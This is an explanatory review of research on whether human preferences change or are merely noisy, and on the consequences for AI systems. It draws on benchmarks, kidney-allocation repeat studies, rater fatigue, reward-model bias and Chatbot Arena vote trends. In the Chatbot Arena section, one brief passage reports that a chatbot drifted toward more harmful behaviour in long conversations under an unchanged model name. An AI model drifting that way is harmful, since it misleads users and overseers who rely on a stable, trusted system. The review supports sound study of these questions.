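*HorizonBench* tests whether a chatbot can infer that a simulated user's preference has changed when she mentions the event that changed it but doesn't say what she now prefers. One simulated user, a restaurant owner, likes encouragement in the form of stories. After a series of events that include a fire and a national award, she prefers step-by-step plans. When she later asks for a boost of confidence before a debate, the model has to choose among five replies, one of which tells the kind of story she used to like. Including a reply that fits her old preference helps distinguish a failure to update from other mistakes.

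The test has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. The best of the 25 models in the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the conversations, which partly explains the low scores.

A smaller experiment with two newer models is more informative because it changes the evidence while keeping the 200 questions the same:

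| What the model receives | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| All the conversations | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the main difficulty wasn't finding the evidence. Stating the change did help, which suggests the models often failed to infer it from the event. Search tools don't solve this problem either. With one standard tool, Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%, because a conversation about a new job or an illness shares few words with a later question, such as how to phrase advice.

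People can usually make the inference, at least in an easier version of the task. Three annotators read the old preference and the user's messages about the event, and a majority chose the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases. But the annotators knew which preference to consider, whereas the models had to work that out.

An event is weaker evidence of changed preferences in real life than it is in the test. To make the simulation realistic, the researchers also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six relevant preferences before and after events they had planned. Two to five of these ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale after only 17.5% of the events. An assistant that assumed someone's preferences had changed after every new job or holiday would usually be wrong, so it is often better for the assistant to ask whether they have changed.

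### When to ask

A question is worthwhile if the robot would otherwise risk a mistake that matters more than the interruption. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the robot should ask when:

probability that its best guess is wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

Suppose that following the wrong goal is ten times as bad for the owner as being asked a question, and count the loss from a question as 1. After one push away from the vase, the robot in the switching example assigns a 21% probability to her goal having changed. Keeping the old goal has an expected loss of 2.1, so the robot should ask. After two pushes, adopting the new goal has an expected loss of 1.3, so it should still ask, though only just. After three, the expected loss is below 0.1, and the robot should avoid the vase without asking.

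This rule works only if the right goal is among the candidates. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot should also stop and ask when β is probably low for every goal it considers. They didn't test such questions, but their method indicates that the question should be open-ended. If the robot asked "What should I do differently?", the owner could say that she wants the parcel level, which she couldn't do if it asked "Do you want the direct route, or should I avoid the vase?" The robot might still need new software to act on her answer.

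The owner's answer may also fail to show whether her goal has changed. Even after a sentence had stated the new preference outright, GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong reply about half the time. The owner may not know why she pushed, or may describe what she wants today when the robot needs to know what she will want next month. If she misjudges the brakes, she will honestly answer yes to "Did you mean to brake there?", but asking "Where did you want the parcel to go?" would reveal the mistake. If the robot has talked her into a new preference, she may sincerely confirm it without realising where it came from.

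## Experiments that ask the same people again

The household could check the owner's answer by asking her the same question a week later. If she answers differently, she may have changed her mind, or she may never have had a firm view. In the Bradley-Terry model, someone who chooses A over B 80% of the time gives two different answers on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of repeats, even if her preference never changes. Changed answers therefore suggest a changed preference only if they are more common than this noise would produce, or if they mostly go in one direction.

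### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which one in each pair should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Participants could take part in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

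Each session had 60 comparisons. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, so someone who finished all five sessions judged each of these pairs ten times. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and the facts to make the repeats harder to recognise. In the easiest pairs, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four facts favoured each.

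One of the researchers' two measures of change was response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match their most common answer. It ranges from 50% to 100%, but someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would score about 62% on average, so it makes random answers look steadier than they are.

Model stability compares whole sessions. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each session's answers and used it to predict the person's choices in 10,000 random comparisons. They then calculated how much more often two sessions' models agreed than chance would explain:

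model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that agree on 80% of comparisons, when chance alone would give 50%, score 0.6.

Each measure can miss what the other detects. Someone might begin to care more about time on the waiting list but still choose the same patient in all six repeated pairs, because other facts decide those choices. Only the session models could reveal this change. Someone else might weigh the facts the same way in every session but waver when two patients seem equally deserving. Their repeated answers would change, but their session models might stay much the same.

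Depending on the question, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual one. Answers changed more often on pairs the person found difficult and among people who took more facts into account. Agreement between session models fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median of each measure:

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | How their decisions changed |
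|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | They relied more on their most important fact |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | The same, but they began with more complex rules |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Little change; they kept using many facts |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | The weights they gave to the facts shifted most |

These labels are relative, since a median split puts about half of the people in the less steady category no matter how consistent everyone is. The model stability score adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions, so people who attended fewer sessions may have looked less steady than they were.

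### Predicting later answers

People with unsteady answers were harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least steady group than in the steadiest. The difference was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, although this model made more errors in every group.

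To test whether predictions became outdated, the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on the later ones. In the least steady group, error grew significantly with the number of questions since training, except after training on session 2 (p = 0.06). A further regression covered all four groups. The table converts its results, assuming natural logarithms, into the approximate change in error after a tenfold increase in the number of questions since training, in percentage points:

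| Repeated answers, session models | Trained on session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier, steadier | +1 | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| Steadier, less steady | 0 | +1 | +6 | −1 |
| Less steady, steadier | +3 | +3 | −1 | +5 |
| Less steady, less steady | +3 | +1 | +3 | +5 |

Error grew in most cases, even in the steadiest group, but with no consistent pattern across sessions. The growth was much smaller than the 16-point gap between the groups, so most of the difficulty in predicting the least steady people was present from the start, which suggests noise more than drift.

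Even the growth doesn't prove that anyone's values changed, because a network trained on people's early answers would also make more errors later if people had become careless. Training and testing another network on answers from a late session would help to distinguish carelessness from a change in values. The new network should do well if people had adopted new values and badly if their answers had become more random.

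### How much disagreement chance can explain

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) provides a baseline from two earlier studies with a similar design. It analysed the choices of 19 people in one study and 52 in the other, over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. In the larger study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when the right choice seemed obvious to almost everyone, but only 86% to 88% of the time in controversial cases. Of the 52 people, 47 changed their answer to a repeated question at least once. Accidental clicks probably explain few of these changes, because the program asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time.

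The researchers also simulated a decision-maker who always followed one fixed rule, and fitted a separate model to each session of its answers. The table shows how often different models predicted the same choice, without a correction for chance:

| Models compared | Study of 19 people | Study of 52 people |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
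| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Models of the same person disagreed on about 20% of comparisons, while models of the simulated decision-maker, which followed a fixed rule, disagreed on nearly 12%. More than half of the disagreement would therefore arise even if people were perfectly consistent, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that people changed how they decided. However, people whose values stayed the same but who wavered on close calls would also produce a gap, because the simulated decision-maker never wavered. A fairer baseline would keep its weights fixed but make its answers as inconsistent as people's were on the repeated questions.

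This problem makes the correlation with time in the later study more informative than the overall disagreement. Errors from fitting a model to 60 answers should be about as large whether the sessions are two days apart or eight. But the correlation was weak, and growing carelessness could also have caused it.

People were less consistent when the model gave the two patients similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues point out that some may have been indifferent. A person who considers two patients equally deserving can choose a different one each day without changing their mind. An AI that always adopted the latest choice would then be following a random pick.

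### Using repeats to measure noise

People are no more consistent when they compare chatbot responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people choosing between risky options they found almost equally attractive repeated their earlier choice 70.8% of the time. Reversal rates of up to a third are common in such research.

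The chatbot raters' 32% disagreement rate is what we would expect if their preferences stayed the same and they chose their preferred answer 80% of the time. That level of consistency also matches the hardest kidney questions, where up to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual one. A developer who sees a third of repeated labels change therefore has no reason yet to conclude that preferences have changed.

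The direction of the changes is more informative. If preferences stay the same, people should switch from A to B about as often as from B to A, however noisy their answers are. Suppose 1,000 people judge a pair twice and 320 of them switch. If 160 switch each way, the changes look like noise, but if 240 switch from A to B and 80 from B to A, A's share has fallen by 16 percentage points. This test works for groups, but it misses changes in which equal numbers of people move in opposite directions.

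*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) applies this test to two people who labelled passages from research papers, with "annoying" as one of the possible labels. The first person kept 61 of 80 repeated labels unchanged, and the second kept 67. The first person's labels changed to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, so there was no sign of a shift. In one set of recent papers, the second person labelled 5.6% of passages "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they judged on a different day. But only two of their repeated labels changed to "annoying" and none changed away from it, which is too few changes to confirm a shift.

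Comparing short and long gaps between repeats also helps separate noise from change. If the owner contradicts herself 20% of the time both within an hour and after a month, noise is enough to explain the contradictions. If the rate rises to 35% after a month, something has probably changed. The kidney studies that repeated questions both within and between sessions are well suited to this comparison.

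Repeated questions can also measure how careful a rater is. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes paying raters partly according to how often they agree with themselves, and finds that self-agreement often reveals more about their effort than agreement with experts does. The method assumes that a committed rater stays consistent, so it would penalise someone who had sincerely changed their mind.

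### Fatigue or settled judgement

In the later kidney study, the people with steadier answers based their choices on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations, both consistent with those choices. These people may have grown tired and ignored facts they still considered important, in which case an AI should rely on their earlier choices. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should rely on the later ones.

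One possible test is whether people's choices become more or less consistent. *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling* treats less consistent later choices as a sign of fatigue and more consistent ones as a sign of learning. This test would not settle the kidney case, because a tired person who looks only at the waiting list can still choose consistently.

Response times may add some information. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a standard psychological model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. Here v is the strength of the preference for A over B, b is the amount of evidence the person requires, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z):

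P(A over B) = σ(2bv)

In this model, the average decision time is (b / v) × tanh(bv). Someone who is losing interest might require less evidence, which would lower b, while someone whose preference is weakening would have a lower v. Halving either would reduce A's share by the same amount, but the effects on decision time would be very different:

| Change | Share choosing A | Average time, compared with before |
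|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 100% |
| Preference half as strong | 67% | 111% |
| Half as much evidence required | 67% | 28% |

A developer could use this difference to distinguish hasty answers from weaker preferences, although tired people may also think more slowly. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets don't yet include response times.

In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took longer to give answers that differed from their usual one. For one controversial pair, unusual answers took an average of 13.7 seconds and usual ones took 9.1. This suggests that people were struggling with close decisions and not just rushing.

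### Measured evidence of fatigue

Fatigue is easiest to identify when researchers know the right answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of people labelling 200 images each. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. The objects in the images hadn't changed, so the labels must have become less reliable. The researchers chose this person as an extreme example, so the case shows that such drift happens, but not how often.

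It is harder to recognise when the answers are matters of judgement. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, asked three students to label the sentiment of more than 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Over seven batches, the students' agreement beyond chance fell from 0.92 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two of them also repeated the same label in longer runs more often, as people might when they stop paying attention.

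The students worked faster as the project went on, but speed did not predict agreement. Their largest increase in speed came before agreement fell. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that tests and deadlines made the students spread out their work in later batches. Tiredness, busier schedules and gradual changes in how each student understood the labels could all have contributed to the fall in agreement.

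Large studies of professional work give reason to be cautious about blaming fatigue. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied nurses who assess callers to a Swedish medical advice line. They specified their hypotheses and tests in advance, because earlier researchers could often find some pattern in their data and attribute it to fatigue. They expected tired nurses to fall back on their most common rating and to rate cases as more urgent. In all the main tests, the data were more than 22 times as probable under the hypothesis of no effect as under the hypothesis of the expected effect. The results don't rule out weaker effects or effects in other settings, and people who judge chatbots for hours may behave differently from trained nurses.

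### Asking people for their reasons

Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers should collect people's reasons as well as their choices. An AI might follow the change if a person says "I now think waiting time matters more than age", but it would have reason to ignore the new answers if the person says "I was tired and just looked at the first line". The researchers also suggest letting people comment on the goals the AI has inferred.

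Their own data show that such reports can be incomplete. At the end of the fifth session, the researchers asked people how much each fact had influenced them. The people with the steadiest answers had the largest gap between what they reported and what their choices implied, because they reported using more facts than they apparently did.

People can even explain choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then justify their choice. In four trials per person, the next page showed the rejected response as if it were the chosen one. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the accuracy of the other response, which said Lucifer was a planet.

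This doesn't mean that people's reasons for their real choices are usually wrong. In Wu's study, some explanations matched the original choice even though the person had not reported the swap. But a developer should test a stated reason before relying on it. If someone says that waiting time now matters more to them, the developer can check whether their choices between new patients who differ in waiting time and age reflect that.

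The kidney studies also can't show how far preferences move over months or years, because they lasted at most two weeks. The participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions. Doctors who allocate real kidneys may have more settled views, and patients who need a kidney may have stronger ones.

### Strain that many raters share

In most of these studies, mistakes by different people would partly cancel out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis is more worrying for developers, because it concerns strain that pushes many raters in the same direction. If s is a rater's state, such as rested or distressed, and r(A | s) is the score that a rater in that state gives to response A, the reward model learns from the average over all states:

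P(A over B) = average over s of σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s))

In the simplest case, a fraction f of judgements come from raters under strain, which changes their probability of choosing A by δ. If p₀ is the probability without strain, the recorded share is:

recorded share = p₀ + f × δ

Suppose response A comforts the user at once and response B offers practical advice. If rested raters choose A half the time, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose it in a fifth of the judgements, A's recorded share rises to 50% + 0.2 × 15% = 53%. Collecting more labels would not remove this shift, and training can enlarge it. The shift adds 0.12 to A's advantage in score. If the penalty for departing from the original model is 0.1, the ideal trained model's odds of giving A instead of B rise by a factor of e^(0.12 / 0.1), or about 3.3.

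Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Raters could also all shift together without agreeing any less, so checks like the one on the Setswana labels could miss the shift.

There is no direct evidence yet that this happens to people who compare chatbot responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk rely mainly on reports of psychological strain among content moderators, and their numbers are illustrative. They propose an audit with 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases. Auditors would collect at least five responses to each prompt from a model and measure features such as how early it validates the user's feelings and how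 soon it turns to practical help. If strained raters had rewarded immediate comfort, the model should offer more of it in response to distress but not to neutral requests.

A company could also have designed its model to behave this way, so the audit alone can't identify the cause. The planned pilot would only check whether the measurements work, using three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. It couldn't isolate the effect of human strain, because GPT-4o provided preference ratings for part of that model's training.

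Testing the hypothesis directly requires records of individual raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters will increasingly prefer comforting responses as they see more distressing material, but only the companies that collect the labels could check this. They also suggest controlled experiments under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review. Researchers could include hidden repeats in such an experiment by having everyone judge the same pairs of responses before and after a randomly assigned set of neutral or distressing tasks. If strain shifts judgements, the distressed group should move further towards the comforting responses than the neutral group. Repeating the pairs after a few days' rest would show whether their judgements move back.

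## Chatbot Arena votes on models that did not change

The kidney experiments lasted two weeks at most, but a public website called Chatbot Arena accidentally came close to running a much longer test. In 2023 and 2024, hundreds of thousands of visitors compared chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one, and the chatbots stayed the same for months.

Their votes are relevant when users complain that a chatbot has got worse, as users of almost every popular chatbot have at some point. The company that runs the chatbot then needs to know whether it has deteriorated or its users have become harder to please, because either could lead to the same complaints.

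### When the system did change

In 2023, many people were convinced that GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared its March and June versions. The March version correctly identified whether a number was prime 84.0% of the time, and the June version 51.1%. But the June version was better at questions that required combining several facts, and the older model GPT-3.5 had improved on prime numbers, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

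Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that an early version of this study had tested only prime numbers. They added composite numbers without small factors and found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model "composite". GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but they saw no evidence that it had lost any ability. The 84.0% figure comes from a later version of the study with equal numbers of primes and composites, but more than four fifths of the composites in the range tested are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which makes them easy to recognise. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off.

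Later complaints have sometimes been right. In 2026, users reported that the coding assistant Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced this to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. At first, the company found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. All three changes were in the software around the model, so checking that the model was the same would not have revealed them.

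A model can also change while its name stays the same. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) rated the March version of GPT-4 at 1201 and the June version at 1152, so the older one should score about 57% against the newer one. But Arena had replaced the March version with the June version in late June, so the voters or their questions might have differed between the two periods. The older version had also never faced the newest rivals. LMSYS therefore put it back online, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well against other models, which suggested that people really did prefer it.

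### Comparing each pair with itself

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used Arena's votes to look for changes in the judges. A visitor to the site types any prompt, reads answers from two models whose names are hidden until after the vote, and clicks one of four buttons: the first is better, the second is better, tie, or both are bad. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they chose comparisons over scores because it is hard to get many people to grade by the same standard. However, "both are bad" is an absolute judgement, because it means that neither answer was good enough.

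The analysis covers 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, each between two fixed model versions. Some models were dated releases that their developers had promised not to change, such as gpt-4-0613, and others were open models with published weights. Chen, Zheng and Zhu excluded 23 models whose names could refer to changing versions, leaving 106 models in 2,231 different pairs.

They assume that a voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_A and q_B, and has a threshold r for what is acceptable. The voter rejects both answers when:

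max(q_A, q_B) < r

Otherwise, the voter generally picks the better one. Suppose the answers have qualities of 6 and 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 will choose the first, but one with a threshold of 7 will click "both are bad", even though she also thinks the first is better.

Rejections can therefore rise because people raise their thresholds, or because they read more closely and notice more mistakes, which lowers the quality they perceive. Chen, Zheng and Zhu call voters "pickier" in both cases. Rejections can also rise if the answers really are worse, perhaps because people are asking harder questions.

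The overall share of rejections would be misleading here, because the mix of models on Arena kept changing. Suppose voters reject both answers 30% of the time for a weak pair of models and 10% for a strong pair, then become stricter until they do so 40% and 20% of the time. If the site shows only the weak pair at first and only the strong pair at the end, the overall share falls from 30% to 20%, even though it rose by 10 points for each pair. Chen, Zheng and Zhu avoid this by comparing each pair only with itself:

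probability of "both are bad" = α_pair + β × months since May 2023

Each pair has its own α, which accounts for how good its models are. β is the average monthly change within pairs.

### More rejections, but a steady ranking

They estimated β at 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average rejection rate of 17.1%. At that pace, the rejection rate for the same two models would rise by about 21 points in a year. The rate across the whole site rose only from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, although the models had improved so much that a typical one from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the first.

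Few pairs stayed on the site for the whole period. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and half of the votes came from pairs that the site had used for about two months or less. The long trend therefore combines many shorter, overlapping records. Fourteen pairs allow a simpler check because each received at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024. Rejections rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so rejections rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month.

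The direction of the trend is more certain than its size. For pairs judged over at least six months, the estimate is only 1.10 points a month. Rejections also jumped in the final week, when traffic suddenly rose. Leaving out that week reduces the main estimate to 1.56.

The table shows what happened to the other votes. A decisive vote is a vote for one of the two answers, and the stronger model has the higher Bradley-Terry score, calculated from all the votes.

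| Outcome | Average share | Monthly change, whole period | Monthly change, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model wins, among decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

In 2024, people rejected both answers more and more often, but when they chose one, they picked the stronger model's answer as often as before. The stronger model's share of decisive votes had fallen during the first few months, to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, but from December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. The early figures are based on few votes and a small set of models, so the evidence that comparisons are stable comes mainly from 2024.

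Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because random clicks would have moved the stronger model's share of decisive votes towards 50%, and that share stayed steady. The 95% confidence interval for its change over 2024 runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points, so up to about a ninth of decisive votes could have become random undetected. But if a ninth of all voters had started clicking the four buttons at random, rejections would have risen by less than one point, whereas they rose by about 14.

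### Prompts, settings and the website

The prompts people sent to Arena changed. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the share in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, while mathematics, coding and longer conversations became more common. Harder questions could make unchanged models fail more often, even if voters' standards stayed the same.

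Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this and other explanations by adjusting for them or by looking only at votes that they should not affect:

| Votes or adjustment | Monthly rise in rejections, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for language, code, mathematics and seven signs of difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single question | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 |
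| Open models | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between 11 major changes to the website | 2.61 |
| Within periods between all 56 changes to the website | 1.03 |

The trend remains in every test, but the tests for prompts have a weakness because the public record of votes includes only labels such as "requires creativity", not the prompts themselves. Two prompts with the same labels can differ greatly in difficulty. The recorded features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. Chen, Zheng and Zhu calculated that, if unrecorded features biased the trend in proportion to the recorded ones, all the features together would have to explain about 23% of the variation to cancel it. That seems a lot for a single vote, but only repeated votes on identical prompts could settle the question. Prompts marked as very common show a similar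 rise of 1.61 points, but they have too few votes to rule out no change.

The Claude Code case shows that a model can behave differently even when its weights stay the same. Arena or a developer could have changed the hidden instructions or settings of a supposedly fixed model. Many such changes would alter the length of its answers, so the researchers checked 40 models and found only eight with a stable length. The rise was smaller for these eight, so changed settings may have had some effect, although the eight also faced different opponents and voters. The check could miss a bug that made a model forgetful without changing the length of its answers.

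Changes to the website don't seem to affect rejections much. At the 11 major ones, rejections jumped up or down by an average of 1.6 points, the same as on 36 ordinary dates used for comparison. The only two statistically significant jumps were downward. However, the researchers know when programmers changed the code but not exactly when visitors first saw the new page.

### The same voters and new ones

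Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed 24,508 voters who were active over at least a month and found that their own rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. The rise was 2.30 points when the same voter judged the same pair of models more than a month apart. Ratings of an unchanged product often fall because enthusiasts try it first and more critical people arrive later, but that wouldn't make individual voters stricter. Short-term inconsistency in repeated choices wouldn't explain the rise either, because it should produce changes in both directions.

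New voters became stricter too. Each month, newcomers' first recorded votes became 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair of models. Earlier voting on Arena should not have influenced these votes. Newcomers may have become used to better chatbots elsewhere, or the people who arrived later may have been more critical already.

These results depend on recognising voters by their network address. Several people in an office can share one address, so if a stricter colleague took over the voting, it would look like one person becoming stricter. A regular voter with a new address would look like a newcomer. People with at least ten earlier votes rejected both answers 2.56 points more often than others in the same month, so these misidentified regulars could inflate the trend in first votes, but only if they made up a growing share of apparent newcomers.

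If better chatbots raised people's standards, they did so slowly. Voters were no harsher right after seeing an especially strong model than after seeing a weaker one. Arena chose the models, so voters couldn't have influenced this comparison by picking their favourites. But the average quality of the models rose almost in a straight line, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew steadily, such as people's experience of spotting chatbots' mistakes. The data come from people interested enough in AI to compare chatbots for free, and end in August 2024, so they don't show how quickly other users' standards changed or whether standards have continued to rise.

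### Re-anchoring with fixed models

A developer often needs to know whether one particular model has got worse, whatever the reason for the overall trend. Fixed references can help by showing how much judgements of everything else have moved. Chen, Zheng and Zhu call this re-anchoring, and tested it on 18 fixed models as follows:

1. They set aside every vote involving the model they wanted to check.
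2. Using the remaining pairs of fixed models, they estimated how much higher or lower rejections were in each calendar month, again comparing each pair only with itself.
3. They subtracted these monthly differences from the votes on the model they had set aside.
4. They measured the trend that remained.

Suppose rejections involving one model rise by 10 points between January and June, while rejections for the other pairs rise by 9. Subtracting the 9 leaves one point, and only that point might be specific to the model. If a faulty update had made the model worse, its rejections would have risen by more than those for the other pairs, and the subtraction would leave that difference.

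Before this adjustment, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average increase across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Someone who tracked each model separately might have concluded that 17 had deteriorated. After the adjustment, the average increase was 0.19 points a month. Rejections still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one.

Re-anchoring can't show what caused the shared trend, because it removes the trend equally well whether the cause was harder prompts, a new website or stricter voters. It also works best when the reference models resemble the one being checked. Rejections rose faster for open models than for the dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions, so using only open models as references would subtract too much from a model like GPT-4 and could hide a real decline.

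Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest that saved answers to fixed prompts would be a stricter reference than an unchanged model, which can still give worse answers if it receives harder questions. If people rejected the same saved answers more often, the cause would have to be the people or the way the website presented the answers.

### Old recordings and old biopsies

Researchers in other fields have already collected new ratings of saved items. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, asked 304 people to rate recordings from 187 sources, mostly computer voices from competitions held between 2008 and 2020. For each competition, the new average ratings correlated at 0.91 or higher with the original ones, so the voices kept nearly the same order. But the scores typically differed from the originals by 0.2 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale,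 depending on the competition.

This is the same pattern as on Arena, but time isn't the only possible cause. The new listeners were native Japanese speakers judging English recordings, and they heard voices from many years together. Cooper and Yamagishi attribute the differences in scores to this new context. A mediocre voice may sound good next to a terrible one, so a score can change without anybody's standards changing over time.

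The stakes are much higher with medical samples. *Low‐risk prostate lesions* (Semsarian, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reviews four studies in which pathologists re-examined the same prostate tissue years later, and all four found that the diagnosis had drifted. In the most recent study, pathologists gave 66% of cases first diagnosed between 1985 and 1995 a more serious grade than before, and only 3% a less serious one. Ordinary disagreement between pathologists would have produced a more even mix. The profession had changed its official criteria in the meantime, so many of the new grades reflect a deliberate change in the standard. A program trained on the original grades would reproduce a standard that pathologists no longer use.

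### Labels from different years

Developers who collect absolute judgements of chatbot answers, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", face a similar problem. Suppose people rejected 16% of a chatbot's answers in 2023 and 20% of its successor's in 2024, while rejections of unchanged chatbots rose by 8 points. The successor would look worse, even though people with the 2023 standard would have rejected only about 12% of its answers. A reward model trained on both sets of labels without their dates could learn to prefer the older chatbot's style.

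Comparing answers side by side largely avoids this problem, because one voter applies the same standard to both. A rising standard can still affect a ranking, depending on how the ranking counts votes that reject both answers. In their own ratings, Chen, Zheng and Zhu count "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger of two models always wins two thirds of decisive votes, but those votes fall from 64% to 50% of the total. Its average score then drops from about 61% to 58%, and its lead shrinks from 75 rating points to 58. The weaker model appears to catch up, even though voters who choose between the two prefer the stronger one as often as before. Counting only decisive votes would avoid this.

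Even comparisons go out of date when people start asking different questions. Singh and colleagues simulated four models with different strengths on two kinds of task, and gradually shifted the votes from one kind to the other. Removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking of all four, because the removed model's score reflected only the first phase. A developer who pools old and new comparisons therefore has to check that the prompts are similar, preferably by keeping some of the same models in both sets.

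### Whether a higher standard is a new objective

A higher threshold for accepting an answer doesn't change which of two answers a person prefers. The goal stays the same for a chatbot that gives the best answer it can, much as reward shaping changes the rewards but not the best policy. If the developer mistook the extra rejections for a change in taste, it might retrain the chatbot to answer in a style people like less.

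The threshold matters when better answers take longer. Suppose a chatbot can give an answer of quality 6 at once, or one of quality 8 after ten minutes. Someone with a threshold of 5 may be happy with the quick answer, but someone with a threshold of 7 needs the slow one. If people's thresholds have risen, their objective has changed, and the chatbot should respond by taking the ten minutes more often. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore recommend that platforms report both current satisfaction and a version adjusted to a fixed standard.

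If people are reading more closely, their objective may not have changed. Someone might want correct answers in both 2023 and 2024, but miss half of the errors in 2023 and catch most of them in 2024. Her newer labels are better evidence even of what she wanted in 2023, so the developer should trust the old ones less. If her threshold has risen instead, the old labels were accurate when she gave them.

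Arena's votes can't show whether people are reading more closely or have raised their standards, because both can produce the same vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest using answers with known flaws. For example, researchers could show people the same saved answers every few months, some with a planted mistake and others correct but plain. If people increasingly rejected only the answers with mistakes, they would probably be reading more closely. If they also rejected more of the plain ones, their standards would probably have risen.
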